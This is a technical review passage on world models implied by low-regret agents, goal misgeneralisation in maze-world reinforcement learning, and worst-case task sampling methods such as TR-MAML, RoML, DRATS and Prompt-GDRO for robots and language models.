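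Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, proved that an agent has to learn such a model if it is to cope with a wide enough range of changes. In their setting, the agent observes some of the variables, makes one decision, and receives a utility that depends on the decision and the variables. The environment can change through local interventions, which alter a variable without reference to the others. An intervention might hold a temperature at 20 degrees, or add 5 to whatever it would have been. Each changed environment is a separate task, and so is each random mixture of such changes. The agent is told which change has occurred but gets no practice afterwards, and it must satisfy

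average utility after the change ≥ best achievable average − δ

for every mixture of local interventions. In other words, its largest regret over all these tasks is at most δ.

If δ is 0, the agent's decisions determine the complete causal model of every variable that influences the utility, directly or through other variables. If δ is small, they determine an approximate model. Its errors grow in proportion to δ, and it may leave out links with weak effects. Richens and Everitt also proved the converse, that anyone with an approximately correct causal model can work out low-regret decisions for all these changes, and for any other utility that depends on the same variables.

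The proof recovers the model from the points where the agent's decision switches. Suppose an agent earns 1 for correctly guessing whether a pump will leak. If an engineer keeps the pump cool, it stays dry with probability 0.8, but the person reconstructing the model does not know this. They ask the agent to guess in a case where the engineer's action is random. With probability q the engineer only cools the pump, and otherwise the engineer also drills a hole in it, so it certainly leaks. The pump then stays dry with probability 0.8q, so "dry" is the better guess when 0.8q is above ½. An optimal agent therefore switches at q = 0.625, and the person can recover the 0.8 by dividing ½ by 0.625.

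Asking the same questions about a pump that the engineer keeps hot gives a second probability. If the two probabilities differ, temperature affects leaks. The full proof starts with the variables that directly affect the utility and works back to their causes.

An agent with some regret may switch too early or too late. In the pump example, the wrong guess gives an average regret of |1.6q − 1|, so an agent with a regret limit of 0.1 could switch anywhere between q = 0.5625 and q = 0.6875. The estimate of 0.8 could then be as low as 0.73 or as high as 0.89, and a real effect of temperature smaller than this margin could go unnoticed.

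The theorem needs several conditions:

- The agent's decision does not influence the other variables that determine its utility.
- No single decision is best however the environment behaves.
- The person reconstructing the model knows the utility function and the list of variables, and the list includes all common causes.

It also has rare exceptions. For example, a variable that changes only the spread of the utility, and not its average, never affects the best decision, so decisions can't reveal it.

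Real agents usually have to discover a change through their own observations. Richens and Everitt reply that responding to a known change is easier, so any knowledge it requires is also necessary when the change is unknown. A bigger limitation is that the agent must cope with changes to every variable and with every mixture of changes. An agent that copes with fewer changes would presumably reveal only part of the model. To test the method, they generated 1,000 random environments with a two-way decision and two hidden variables, each with two values. They showed that an algorithm could recover the causal model from the decisions of agents with limited regret, but these environments are far simpler than a maze.

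The condition that the agent's decision must not affect its environment excludes most reinforcement learning. Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025), in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*, proved a version of the result without this condition and showed how to apply it to sequential decisions with partial observations.

### Transition probabilities from goal-following agents

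Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) kept the environment fixed and varied the goal in *General agents contain world models*. Their agent receives a goal made of sub-goals to reach in order, such as going to the kitchen and then turning on the dishwasher. A goal can also offer alternative sequences, and completing any one counts as success. The depth of a goal is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence. A world model here means an estimate of the transition probability P(s′ | s, a) for every state and action.

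The regret condition is that, for every goal of depth n or less,

agent's probability of success ≥ (1 − δ) × best achievable probability

This limits relative regret, so it applies even to goals that are nearly impossible. If the best policy achieves a goal once in a thousand attempts and δ is 0.1, the agent has to succeed at least 0.9 times in a thousand on average. A limit of 0.1 on ordinary regret would be met even if the agent never achieved that goal.

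Richens and colleagues proved that the agent's choices then determine an estimate of each transition probability p with an error of at most

√(2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

The theorem assumes a finite environment with at least two actions, where transition probabilities never change and every state can be reached from every other. It also assumes that the agent sees the full state and does not choose its actions at random.

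The proof gives the agent a choice between two bets. Suppose pulling a lever opens a door with probability 0.3, and the goal requires the agent to pull it ten times. The door must open at most r times if the agent's first move is to the left, and more than r times if it is to the right. Nothing the agent does later affects the odds of a pull, so its first move shows which bet it treats as better.

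| r | Chance of at most r openings | Chance of more than r openings | Best first move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 85% | Right |
| 2 | 38% | 62% | Right |
| 3 | 65% | 35% | Left |
| 4 | 85% | 15% | Left |

An optimal agent switches from right to left at r = 3, which is the median number of openings, so the probability must be near 3 in 10. With more pulls, the switch gives a more precise estimate of the probability. If δ is 0.5, the agent may take any bet that is at least half as likely to succeed as the better one. Either move is then acceptable at r = 2 and r = 3, so the switch could come at 2, 3 or 4. The proof needs low regret only on a small set of goals like these, not on every goal of the given depth.

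For a transition with probability 0.3, an agent with δ = 0.1 and n = 101 gives an estimate within about 0.07. An agent with δ = 0.9, which may succeed only a tenth as often as the best policy, gives an equally accurate estimate if n is 901. Agents that can follow long instructions must therefore encode accurate transition probabilities even if they often fail.

The guarantee is much weaker for rare events. If a transition has probability 0.001, the error limit for the first of these agents is about 0.005, nearly five times the probability. The agent could treat the event as impossible and still meet the regret condition, even though rare events are often why people want a worst-case objective.

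At a depth of 1, the theorem gives no useful limit. Richens and colleagues proved separately that if an agent only has to bring about a result with its next action, its policy can be optimal without placing any limits on the individual transition probabilities, so the missing limit isn't a weakness of the method. Such an agent only needs to know which action is most likely to work, not how likely it is to work.

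### An accurate model despite complete failures

Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the procedure in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained agents on records of random behaviour and made them more capable by lengthening the records. As the agents learned to follow deeper goals with low average regret, the error in the recovered probabilities fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n, as in the theorem.

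But every agent had the maximum regret of 1 on some goals. The theorem guarantees nothing about such an agent, yet the recovered model was still accurate on average. So an accurate world model is not evidence that an agent has low regret on every task. The experiment also gives no reason to prefer minimax regret to expected return for getting an agent to learn a world model, since low average regret was enough.

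The two theorems by Richens and colleagues concern different kinds of knowledge. Suppose the temperature and pressure in a tank always change in the same step. An agent can plan for any goal if it can predict the next temperature and pressure together, even if it doesn't know which causes the other. But if someone fixes the pressure by hand, the agent needs to know which is the cause. Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to changed environments requires strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in the same environment.

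### Random choices and hidden states

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extended the second theorem to agents whose choices can be random. The extension requires δ to be below ½, because at δ = ½ an agent could toss a coin before each lever bet. It would succeed half the time, which is at least half the best achievable probability, but its choices would reveal nothing about the door.

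Cifuentes also simplified the goals for agents that do not randomise. In the lever example, the agent could choose between betting that the door opens on the next pull and betting that it stays shut for k pulls in a row. With p = 0.3, the probability of three failures in a row is 0.34 and of four is 0.24. An optimal agent therefore prefers the single success to four failures but not to three. Those preferences imply that p lies between about 0.28 and 0.32. Bets like these need only two alternatives each, and the error shrinks as (log n)/n instead of 1/√n.

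The theorem also holds if the agent cannot see the state, even when every state looks the same. Cifuentes calls this somewhat counterintuitive, but it holds because the goals still refer to the real states. After its first move, the agent can wander at random until it has satisfied or failed the goal, and it may never find out which. Its knowledge shows only in its choice of bet. If the goals referred only to what the agent observes, an optimal agent would not always need to know the underlying environment. Cifuentes adds that the result might also fail if the agent had to act quickly, since wandering could take too long.

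These results do not show how an agent works internally. Richens and colleagues note that their theorem proves that the policy contains the information, not that the agent uses it to plan. A vast table listing the right action for every goal and history would satisfy the theorem. Savage's 1954 result constructs beliefs for any sufficiently consistent decision maker, whether or not those beliefs are true, whereas a low-regret agent has to be approximately right about the real environment. If the agent is only required to do well by its own predictions, the same procedure recovers those predictions.

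### The mouse, the cheese and the corner

Goal misgeneralisation occurs when an agent remains competent in new situations but pursues a goal other than the intended one. Abdel Sadek and colleagues study this with a mouse that earns a reward of 1 for reaching a piece of cheese. In nearly all the training mazes, the cheese is in the top left corner. Going to the corner is a proxy goal because it calls for the same behaviour as the true goal on almost every training task. If the cheese is later somewhere else, a mouse that has learned the proxy will still navigate to the corner and miss the cheese.

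They divide tasks according to whether pursuing the proxy perfectly can cost the agent anything:

- On a non-separating task, every policy that is optimal for the proxy is also optimal for the true goal. A maze with the cheese in the corner is an example.
- On a separating task, at least one policy that is optimal for the proxy falls short of the best achievable return on the true goal by more than some amount C. Most mazes with the cheese elsewhere are of this kind.

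Training on non-separating tasks does not penalise a policy that pursues the proxy perfectly. "Goal" here refers only to behaviour. A mouse pursues the corner if its actions are the best way to get there, whatever happens inside its network.

### Why a proxy can pass under expected return

Suppose returns run from 0 to 1, separating tasks make up a share α of the training distribution, and training may stop at any policy whose expected return is within ε of the best. In their first theorem, Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if α is no larger than ε, at least one of these policies pursues the proxy on every task.

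A mouse that always goes to the corner loses nothing on the non-separating tasks and at most 1 on each separating task, so its average loss in training is at most α, which is within the tolerance ε. If separating tasks make up a share β of the tasks the agent meets after training, the same policy loses more than βC on average. For example, with ε = 0.01, α = 0.01, β = 1 and C = 0.5, the average loss rises from at most 0.01 in training to more than 0.5 in use.

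The theorem proves that such a policy exists, but it does not show that training will find it. A policy that goes to the cheese is also acceptable, and which of the two training produces depends on the network and the learning algorithm.

### Why near-optimal minimax regret rules it out

The second theorem assumes that the agent can see which task it faces. One policy could then, in principle, act optimally on every task, so the smallest possible maximum regret is 0. A policy within ε of this minimum has regret of at most ε on every task, so its average regret is also at most ε under any distribution over these tasks, including one that consists entirely of separating tasks.

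The argument applies to any proxy, including one nobody has thought of, because it does not depend on what the proxy is. It rules out a policy that loses more than C on some separating task only if C is at least ε, so a proxy that loses less than ε on every task could still pass. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also prove the reverse, that if a policy is within ε of the best under every distribution of the tasks, its largest regret is at most ε. If the generator only finds tasks whose regret is within some margin of the maximum, the guarantee weakens by that margin.

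The two theorems use the same ε, but under expected return it limits the average loss, while under minimax regret it limits the loss on every task. Suppose separating tasks make up 0.0001 of training and ε is 0.01. A mouse that ignores the cheese lowers the average by at most 0.0001, which is within ε. To guarantee an average loss of no more than 0.01 on the separating tasks, training on expected return would have to come within 0.000001 of the best average. The difference disappears when ε is zero, because a policy that maximises expected return exactly is optimal on every task with positive probability in training, provided the agent sees which task it faces.

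The theorems therefore do not show that minimax regret achieves more with the same amount of optimisation. The practical case for it is that a generator can make the stricter condition easier to reach. If the generator raised the share of separating mazes from 0.0001 to ½, a mouse that ignored the cheese would lose up to ½ of its average return, which would give training a strong signal to correct the behaviour. Experiments are needed to establish whether real generators do this.

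### Correct rewards and access to rare tasks

The guarantee depends on correct rewards for the separating tasks. If a designer had mistakenly rewarded the mouse for reaching the corner, regret would be highest where the mouse failed to get there, and training would teach the proxy more thoroughly. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that designers may well specify rewards wrongly in unusual cases, which are the cases this method prioritizes.

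The training program must also be able to produce separating tasks. Nobody has to recognise these tasks in advance, because their high regret identifies them. But if the simulator can only put cheese in the corner, no method of choosing among its tasks will reveal the problem.

The second theorem changes if the agent can't see everything that matters. The guaranteed loss is then ε plus the irreducible regret on the hardest distribution minus the irreducible regret on the distribution the agent faces. In the hidden-prize example, the difference is 0.4, which is also what the minimax regret policy loses by guessing evenly. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest that a refinement like that of Beukman and colleagues could help, but it would not change the policy in this example.

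Maximin does not give the same protection, because if even one maze in the set is impossible, a mouse that always goes to the corner ties with one that reaches the cheese whenever it can.

### Three grid worlds

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested the theory in three worlds where the agent could see the whole maze. Langosco and colleagues had demonstrated goal misgeneralisation in similar games in 2022. The last column gives the approximate share of separating tasks at which domain randomisation, which samples from a fixed distribution, began to produce agents that pursued the true goal.

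| World | True goal | Proxy | Most training tasks | Separating tasks | Share needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | Reach the cheese | Reach the top left corner | Cheese in the corner | Cheese elsewhere | 10% |
| Cheese on a Dish | Reach the cheese | Reach the dish | Cheese and dish together | Cheese and dish apart | 1% |
| Keys and Chests | Open chests with keys | Collect keys | 3 keys, 10 chests | 10 keys, 3 chests | 10% |

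In Keys and Chests, opening a chest uses up a key. An agent that collects every key does well when keys are scarce, but when there are ten keys and only three chests, it wastes time collecting keys it cannot use.

The researchers varied the share of separating tasks in the underlying training distribution from 0.00001 to 0.1, and added runs with shares of 0 and 1 for comparison. They tested each agent on 256 separating tasks. Below the thresholds in the table, agents trained with domain randomisation still did well on ordinary tasks and achieved the proxy well on separating tasks, which shows that they had learned the wrong goal rather than simply failed to learn the game.

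In Cheese in the Corner, when 1% of training levels place the cheese away from the corner, a mouse that ignores the cheese loses at most 0.01 of the average return, and domain randomisation did not remove that loss. Much longer training helped only slightly in Cheese on a Dish. Langosco and colleagues found that a 2% share of such levels was enough in one platform game, so the threshold depends on the environment.

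### When the generator finds the rare tasks

The same experiments included robust PLR, which replays randomly generated tasks with high estimated regret, and ACCEL, which also edits them. Each method ran with two measures of regret. The exact measure subtracted the agent's current average return from the best achievable return, computed with a graph algorithm. The estimated measure replaced the best achievable return with the highest return the agent had ever had on the task.

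With one exception, the regret-based methods replayed separating tasks more often than they would occur by chance. In Cheese in the Corner, when 1% of tasks were separating tasks, all of these methods produced agents that went to the cheese, while domain randomisation failed. Some also succeeded at lower shares. ACCEL with exact regret did well in all three worlds at every positive share tested, down to one separating task in 100,000. Robust PLR with estimated regret was generally the least robust of the regret-based methods.

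Every method except ACCEL with exact regret failed in at least some of the worlds when the share of separating tasks fell below a threshold, which varied by method. The second theorem has no such threshold because it assumes a generator that can always choose the worst task. A replay method has to draw a separating task by chance before it can replay it. In the main experiments, ACCEL's edits could make more separating tasks from those it had already found, but could not turn an ordinary task into a separating one. When the researchers allowed edits that could, such as moving the cheese out of the corner, ACCEL could prevent misgeneralisation even when the underlying distribution contained no separating tasks.

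The exception was Keys and Chests with estimated regret, where ACCEL did worse than domain randomisation. Suppose an agent spends so long collecting keys that it always opens just one of three chests. Its exact regret is the value of the two chests it misses, but its estimated regret is 0 because its best past return equals its average. A lucky episode that would make the estimate positive is rare with three chests and more likely with ten. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest that ACCEL's flexibility became a disadvantage because the generator was following biased estimates.

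The evidence is therefore stronger for regret as an objective than for the versions of it that designers can use today. The graph algorithm was possible because these worlds are small enough to solve exactly. The tests also measured average return on random separating tasks rather than the largest regret, so they do not show that even the best agents had reached a minimax regret policy.

Misgeneralisation could also be partial. The researchers placed the cheese in each of 122 positions in one maze. As the share of separating tasks rose, or the training method improved, the mouse reached the cheese from more of these positions. An agent can behave as if it wants the cheese when the cheese is in one part of a maze, and as if it wants the corner when the cheese is in another, so a test with only a few positions could give a misleading picture of its goal.

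Abdel Sadek and colleagues did not test learnability. It gives no weight to tasks that the agent never solves, so it could have trouble with a firmly established proxy. If a mouse always went to the corner and stayed there, choosing mazes by learnability would leave out every maze where the cheese was off its route.

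## Training for the worst task in a fixed set, 2020 to 2026

Sometimes a designer has a fixed list of tasks and needs one agent that does well on all of them. The designer can then adjust only how much each task counts in training or how often the agent practises it.

### The worst task after adaptation

Early work of this kind came from meta-learning, in which a model learns to adapt quickly to new tasks. A standard method, model-agnostic meta-learning (MAML), looks for starting weights from which one gradient step on a few examples gives a low average loss, or error, across the training tasks. Collins, Mokhtari and Shakkottai (2020), in *Task-Robust Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning*, replaced the average with the maximum:

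minimise maxᵢ Fᵢ(w)

In this formula, w is the model's starting parameters and Fᵢ(w) is the loss on task i after the gradient step. Their method, TR-MAML, applies Wald's game to a list of tasks. It draws tasks uniformly, multiplies each task's loss by an adjustable weight, and updates w to reduce the total. It then raises the weights of the tasks with high losses.

In one experiment, the model had to fit a sine wave from five points. It trained on 95 easy tasks, with amplitudes up to 1.05, and 5 hard ones, with amplitudes from 4.95 to 5. The test covered 490 tasks across the whole range. TR-MAML reduced the worst average error from 3.89 to 2.82 but raised the mean error from 1.02 to 1.09. Collins and colleagues also prove a bound on the loss for new tasks that are mixtures of the training tasks. A wave of amplitude 3 is not a mixture of smaller and larger waves, so the bound does not cover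 most of this test.

The gains looked larger in a handwriting test, where the model had to tell apart 20 characters from the same alphabet after seeing each one once. TR-MAML raised accuracy on the worst of 25 training alphabets from MAML's 34% to 82%, and on the worst of 20 new alphabets from 50% to 58%. But MAML drew alphabets in proportion to the number of possible 20-character problems, so it drew an alphabet of 40 characters about 600,000 times as often as one of 26. TR-MAML drew alphabets evenly, which may explain much of its advantage. Both methods drew tasks evenly in the sine experiment, so that experiment is the better test of the worst-case objective.

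### Why training on the worst tail wastes data

Greenberg and colleagues applied CVaR to reinforcement learning agents that are not told which task they face and must work it out over a few episodes. The simpler of their two methods updates the policy using only the worst fraction α of each batch of tasks.

In ordinary reinforcement learning, this method is biased. Most algorithms reduce noise by subtracting a baseline, usually the value estimate, from each return. If CVaR is an average over the worst episodes, changing the policy also changes how likely those episodes are, and most baselines then distort the gradient and can even make it point the wrong way. EPOpt, which trained on the worst tenth of simulator runs, did not correct this bias. Greenberg and colleagues prove that the bias disappears when CVaR is an average over tasks, because the policy cannot change how often a task comes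 up.

Training still wastes data. With α = 0.05 and a batch of 100 tasks, the agent learns from only five, and the variance of the gradient estimate is about 20 times as high as it would be with all 100. The program would avoid this increase if it could draw all 100 tasks from the worst 5%.

RoML, their other method, is meant to do this. It draws a batch of tasks from a distribution with adjustable parameters, and the agent trains on the whole batch. RoML then shifts the distribution towards the tasks with the lowest returns, usually the worst fifth of the batch. It corrects for having already oversampled hard tasks, so it keeps targeting the worst 5% of the true distribution instead of drifting towards increasingly extreme tasks.

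In a navigation test, the agent could cross a chasm by a short bridge, which rain made slippery, or take a longer, safer path. An ordinary meta-learning agent took the bridge and occasionally fell. Agents trained for CVaR took the long path, and RoML learned to do so much faster than the method that discards tasks. RoML also raised CVaR in all 18 comparisons on simulated robots, though some gains were negligible. CVaR rose from 1,072 to 1,259 for a running robot whose mass varied, but only from 1,140 to 1,141 in the comparison with the smallest gain. Mean return improved in only five of the 18 comparisons.

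RoML requires the true task distribution and a suitable family of distributions to adjust. If the distributions in that family have a single peak, RoML can oversample only one cluster of hard tasks. This makes it poorly suited to a list of unrelated tasks.

### DRATS: a target for every task

DRATS (Distributionally Robust Adaptive Task Sampling), the method of Corrado and colleagues, keeps a separate probability for each task on the list. The agent is told which task it faces. DRATS uses the return gap introduced earlier, the shortfall from a task's target return:

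gᵢ = max(0, targetᵢ − V(π, i))

The aim is to bring every gap to zero or, if that is impossible, to minimize the largest gap. If the targets are the best achievable returns, the gap is the regret.

Practising only the task with the largest gap would be a poor way to do this, because the agent may make no progress on the others and estimates of their gaps become unreliable. *Multi-Task GRPO* (2026) reports such a collapse in language-model training, where the worst task's weight quickly rose towards one and the others fell almost to zero. DRATS therefore chooses the task probabilities qᵢ to maximise

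Σᵢ qᵢ gᵢ − (1/η) Σᵢ qᵢ log(k qᵢ)

where k is the number of tasks. The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from equal probabilities. It is zero when all tasks are equally likely and grows as the probabilities become more uneven. The parameter η controls sharpness, and the solution is a softmax:

qᵢ = exp(η gᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(η gⱼ)

For three tasks, the rule gives these probabilities:

| Sharpness η | Gap 0.1 | Gap 0.5 | Gap 0.9 |
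|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| 1 | 21.2% | 31.6% | 47.2% |
| 5 | 1.6% | 11.7% | 86.7% |
| 20 | 0.0% | 0.03% | 99.97% |

At η = 5, a task whose gap is 0.4 larger than another's is about 7.4 times as likely to be chosen. If practice reduces the largest gap from 0.9 to 0.5, the probabilities become 6%, 47% and 47%. The ideal task probabilities in NCC, the entropy-bonus method described earlier, follow the same rule with w = 1/η.

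Each round of training has four steps:

1. The program draws tasks with the current probabilities and collects episodes.
2. It estimates the average return on each task, updates the targets if necessary, and rescales the gaps to run from 0 to 1.
3. It moves the probabilities part of the way towards the softmax values and keeps each one above a minimum.
4. It updates the policy using the episodes it has collected.

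Moving only part of the way protects against noise. DRATS rarely draws tasks that the agent has solved, so a small batch may contain no episodes of one. The program then records a return of zero for that task, which makes its gap look large. A full step would shift a lot of practice back to a task that doesn't need it.

### Choosing the targets

When the best achievable return is unknown, DRATS can instead use the highest return the agent has achieved so far. As with MaxMC, this makes the gap look small when the agent is stuck at a low return.

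For tasks that have a definition of success, Corrado and colleagues first set the target to the highest return that the reward rules could allow, which was 5,000 in their robot-arm experiments. They switch to the best observed return once the agent succeeds more than half the time. This keeps the gap large for unsolved tasks, including impossible ones. Suppose an agent has solved 49 of 50 tasks and the last is impossible, with a rescaled gap of 1. At η = 3, the value they used for 50 tasks, the softmax would give the impossible task 29% of all practice for the rest of training, even though its exact regret would be zero. A designer using DRATS therefore has to remove impossible tasks or lower their targets.

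### What the convergence theorem covers

Let πₜ be the policy in round t of T rounds. Corrado and colleagues prove that, for any chosen error ε, a suitable η and enough rounds give

maxᵢ (1/T) Σₜ gᵢ(πₜ) ≤ min over π of maxᵢ gᵢ(π) + ε

The number of rounds needed grows in proportion to 1/ε².

The left-hand side averages each task's gap over training before taking the largest, so the theorem does not limit the gaps of the final policy. Suppose training alternates between a policy with gaps of 1 and 0 on two tasks and a policy with gaps of 0 and 1. Both averages are 0.5, but each policy fails one task completely. To benefit from the guarantee, a designer could save all the policies and draw one at random before each episode.

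The proof also assumes that the learner has low online regret, meaning that for any sequence of task probabilities, its total weighted gap exceeds that of the best single policy in hindsight by at most a constant times √T. Corrado and colleagues cite online gradient descent as meeting this condition, but its standard guarantee requires convexity, which neural network training lacks. Their main experiments used PPO, for which they prove no such bound.

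Even if the assumption held, the bound would guarantee little at the settings they used, because it includes an error of (log k)/η that more training does not reduce. With 50 tasks and η = 3, this error is 1.3, which exceeds the largest possible gap of 1. With 10 tasks and η = 8, it is about 0.29. Guaranteeing an error of 0.1 on 50 tasks would require an η of about 78. In a small grid world, however, η = 8 worked best, values from 2 to 16 did almost as well, and much larger values slowed learning on the easier tasks.

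### Results on simulated robots

Corrado and colleagues compared DRATS with uniform sampling and three adaptive samplers. The first gives more weight to tasks whose returns are changing fastest, and the second, adapted from PLR, gives more weight to tasks with large value errors. The third, Hard First, selects a few of the lowest-scoring unsolved tasks at a time.

In the MuJoCo benchmark, six simulated robots had to learn to move. All the methods did about equally well on four of them, but only DRATS solved both of the others, the four-legged Ant and the Humanoid. Hard First and the version of PLR solved only Humanoid. DRATS gave Ant 40% to 70% of the practice for the first 50 million steps, while the other methods gave it about 30% at most and made no progress on it.

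MetaWorld is a set of tasks for a simulated robot arm, such as opening a window or putting a peg in a hole. In the 10-task version, DRATS gained most on three hard tasks, where after 6 million steps its returns had passed the final returns of uniform sampling. In the 50-task version, it practised tasks such as taking apart an assembled object two to three times as much as the other methods did, and reached much higher returns on them. Hard First often forgot tasks after it had marked them as solved and stopped practising them.

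DRATS also had the highest mean return on all three benchmarks, so raising the worst scores did not require lowering the average. This may be because, under uniform sampling, agents practice so much on tasks they have already solved. The agents were tested on the same tasks they had trained on, so these results do not measure transfer to new ones.

### More practice or a larger weight

A program can give a hard task more influence by drawing it more often or, as TR-MAML does, by drawing all tasks equally and multiplying the hard task's contribution to the update. The two approaches have the same average effect, but they divide episodes among the tasks differently. In the three-task example at η = 5, a batch of 90 episodes would contain about 78 from the hardest task if the program changed the sampling. If it changed the weights, the batch would contain 30 episodes from each task, and the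 hardest task's 30 would determine most of the update.

Corrado and colleagues tested this in a grid world with four tasks, each with a longer route to the goal than the last. Changing the sampling was much more data-efficient than changing the weights. Changing the weights did worse than treating all the tasks equally, because it slowed learning on the easy tasks, whose skills helped with the hard ones. Estimating all four gradients equally well required data in a ratio of 1:1.5:2:4, from the easiest task to the hardest. They made this comparison only in the grid world, so the result may not hold as strongly elsewhere.

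Some recent systems still adjust task weights. *A GPU-Parallel Framework for Heterogeneous Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (2026) weights tasks when training both the policy and the value estimate. This covered 35 of 40 tasks, up from 31 when only the policy was weighted. The experiment compares two ways of weighting, so it does not conflict with the finding that changing the sampling works better.

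### Updates that improve every task

Most earlier work on uneven learning blamed conflicting gradients rather than a lack of practice. A task's gradient is the direction of change in the network's weights that raises the return on that task fastest. In *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning*, Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2020) define two gradients as conflicting when the angle between them is more than 90 degrees. They argue that conflict does the most damage when one gradient is much larger than the other and the gradients change quickly as the weights change. An update to the weights then helps the task with the larger gradient less than expected and hurts the other task more than expected.

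Suppose a network has two weights, and the gradients of its returns on two tasks are (4, 0) and (−1, 1). The table shows how fast each return would change for a very small step.

| Method | Update direction | Change on task 1 | Change on task 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add the gradients | (3, 1) | +12 | −2 |
| PCGrad | (2, 3) | +8 | +1 |
| MGDA | (0.15, 0.77) | +0.62 | +0.62 |

Yu and colleagues' PCGrad removes the part of each gradient that opposes the other, then adds the results. *Multi-Task Learning as Multi-Objective Optimization* (Sener and Koltun, 2018) adapted another method, MGDA, for deep networks. MGDA uses the shortest weighted average of the gradients, which is either zero or gives an update that improves every task.

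If it is zero, the policy is **Pareto stationary**, which means that some weights aᵢ, none negative and with a sum of 1, satisfy

Σᵢ aᵢ ∇V(π, i) = 0

where ∇V(π, i) is the gradient for task i. No direction then raises every return at once, to a first approximation. Every policy that no other policy dominates is Pareto stationary, but a stationary policy may still be dominated by one that is very different.

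Pareto stationarity doesn't rule out complete failure on a task. In this reference's first example, policy 1 scores 0 on task B, yet neither of the other policies dominates it. More generally, once a policy is as good as possible on one task, that task's gradient is zero. Putting all the weight on that task satisfies the equation, so the policy is Pareto stationary even if it fails every other task. A task the agent almost never solves can cause the same problem. In the earlier two-door example, the slope is p(1−p), which is about 0.001 when the agent succeeds one time in a thousand. MGDA without rescaling would put nearly all the weight on that gradient and hardly improve any task. Sener and Koltun's code rescales the gradients first, which helps unless one of them is exactly zero.

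*Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that a Pareto solution may perform unacceptably on a critical task. For example, in an image-classification experiment in *Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent for Multi-task Learning* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2021), adding MGDA lowered accuracy on the main task from 67% to 49% because it favoured two auxiliary tasks at the main task's expense. Liu, Liu and colleagues also point out that the Pareto-stationary point at which MGDA or PCGrad stops can depend on the network's starting weights.

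At each step, CAGrad searches near the average gradient for the update that gives the least-improved task the largest improvement, but training still aims for the best average across tasks. On the 10-task version of MetaWorld, a standard shared agent succeeded 49% of the time, PCGrad 72% and CAGrad 83%. On the 50-task version, the figures were 36%, 50% and 52%. These are averages across tasks, so there could be some tasks that the agents never solved.

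Later evidence casts doubt on how much gradient conflict matters. In both supervised and reinforcement learning, Kurin, De Palma and colleagues (2022), in *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning*, found that no specialised gradient method consistently beat adding the losses, provided that the simple method used standard techniques to stabilise training and reduce overfitting. *SFT Conflicts, RL Coexists* (2026) reports that when language models train by reinforcement learning, the gradients of different tasks are nearly at right angles and interfere much less than in supervised fine-tuning. Corrado and colleagues compared DRATS with other samplers but not with gradient methods. A designer could use DRATS together with a gradient method, since DRATS changes how much data each task gets and gradient methods change how the tasks' gradients are combined.

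## Worst-case objectives and task generators for language models, 2025 to 2026

Language models also train on tasks of very unequal difficulty. In reinforcement learning on checkable problems, each task is a prompt, such as a maths question, and a program scores the answer, for example with 1 if it is correct and −1 if it is wrong. A common algorithm, GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), has the model make several attempts at each prompt and compares them with one another. As Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) explain in *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models*, this comparison replaces the value network that older methods train to predict returns. Attempt j, with reward rⱼ, gets the advantage

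Aⱼ = (rⱼ − mean reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

and training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely. If one attempt in four is correct, its advantage is about 1.73, and each of the others gets −0.58. If all four fail, the rewards are equal and every advantage is 0, so the model learns nothing from that prompt. The same happens if all four succeed. This is awkward for worst-case training, because the prompts with the lowest success rates seldom produce a difference to learn from.

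### Prompt-GDRO

Panaganti, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning*, added an adversary to GRPO that decides how much each prompt counts. Their method, Prompt-GDRO, sorts prompts by how well the model currently does on them, so nobody has to label the problems by topic or difficulty. It works in four steps:

1. For each prompt, the program records whether at least one of eight attempts was correct, and averages this over recent visits. The result estimates pass@8, the probability that at least one of eight attempts succeeds.
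2. It sorts the prompts into ten groups, from a pass@8 below 10% to one of 90% or more. A prompt changes group only if it crosses the boundary by a margin.
3. For each group, it keeps a running average of the training loss and sets the group's weight to exp(0.65 × average loss). This is the softmax rule that DRATS uses, before the weights are rescaled to sum to 1.
4. It multiplies the advantages of each prompt by the weight of its group, up to a limit of 15.

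The adversary therefore changes how much each prompt contributes but not how often it is sampled. In the grid world of Corrado and colleagues, favouring hard tasks this way was less data-efficient than sampling them more often.

### Highest loss does not mean least solved

In most worst-case methods, a high loss means that the agent does badly. The loss in Prompt-GDRO is different. Leaving out a limit on large changes, the loss for one prompt is

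−(average over attempts of ρⱼ Aⱼ) + 0.001 × KL

Here ρⱼ compares the attempt's probability under the current model with its probability under the model that generated it. KL measures how far the model's answers have moved from those it produced before reinforcement learning.

The advantages for each prompt add up to zero. At the start of an update, every ρⱼ is 1, so the first part of the loss is zero for every prompt, however often the model solves it. As the update proceeds, the first part can become positive or negative for prompts with mixed results, but it stays at exactly zero for prompts whose attempts all failed or all succeeded. Only the small KL term can then differ between these last two kinds of prompt, and it reflects how much the model has changed, not how often it fails.

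The group of least-solved prompts may therefore not have the highest loss, and a high weight would do little to improve the model's performance on it. If attempts are independent, a pass@8 below 10% means that the model solves the prompt in less than about 1.3% of single attempts. Training uses four attempts per prompt, so all four fail at least about 95% of the time, and the weight then multiplies advantages of zero. Replacing the loss with the failure rate would make the adversary weight these prompts most heavily, but the model would still have nothing to learn from when all four attempts fail.

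In the experiments, the weights tended to be higher for groups with a pass@8 between 60% and 90%, or about 11% to 25% of single attempts solved. Panaganti and colleagues call this range the reasoning frontier. Early in training, the adversary favoured prompts that were more solvable than the average prompt in the data. It later slightly favoured less solvable prompts, but only for the largest model. When training ended, about 45% of the smallest model's prompts were still in the lowest group. The method therefore behaves more like a rule that favours learnability than like Wald's rule.

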